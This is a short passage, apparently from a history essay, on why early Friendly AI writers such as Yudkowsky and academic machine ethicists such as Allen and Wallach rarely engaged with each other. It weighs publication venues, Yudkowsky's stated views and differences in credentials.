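Allen and Wallach were writing about the next 20 to 50 years, and Muehlhauser and Helm wrote only that many researchers expected an intelligence explosion "sometime in the next century". These forecasts overlap, so the expected speed of the final step probably mattered more than its date.

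The two groups also published in different places. *Creating Friendly AI* first circulated among transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, and much of the later argument took place on mailing lists. The academics wrote for journals and conferences. It is reasonable to infer that this kept them from reading each other, since the first detailed exchanges came after Shulman and his colleagues went to an academic conference. But it can't fully explain the lack of contact, because *Creating Friendly AI* was free online and Wallach had spoken at the institute's meeting.

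Yudkowsky may have left the academics out partly because of his opinion of other work. He wrote in 2001 that the institute considered his theory "superior to the existing body of discourse", and that philosophy should be derived from cognitive science rather than the other way round. These views would have given him less reason to look for help in philosophy journals, but he did not give them as his reason for the omission.

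The evidence about credentials is weaker still. Yudkowsky was self-taught, while most of the machine ethicists held university posts. Some of them may have discounted his work for that reason, but none is on record as doing so. In 2011 a LessWrong reader called for independent peer review of Yudkowsky's work, which is evidence of doubts among his own readers, not among the academics.
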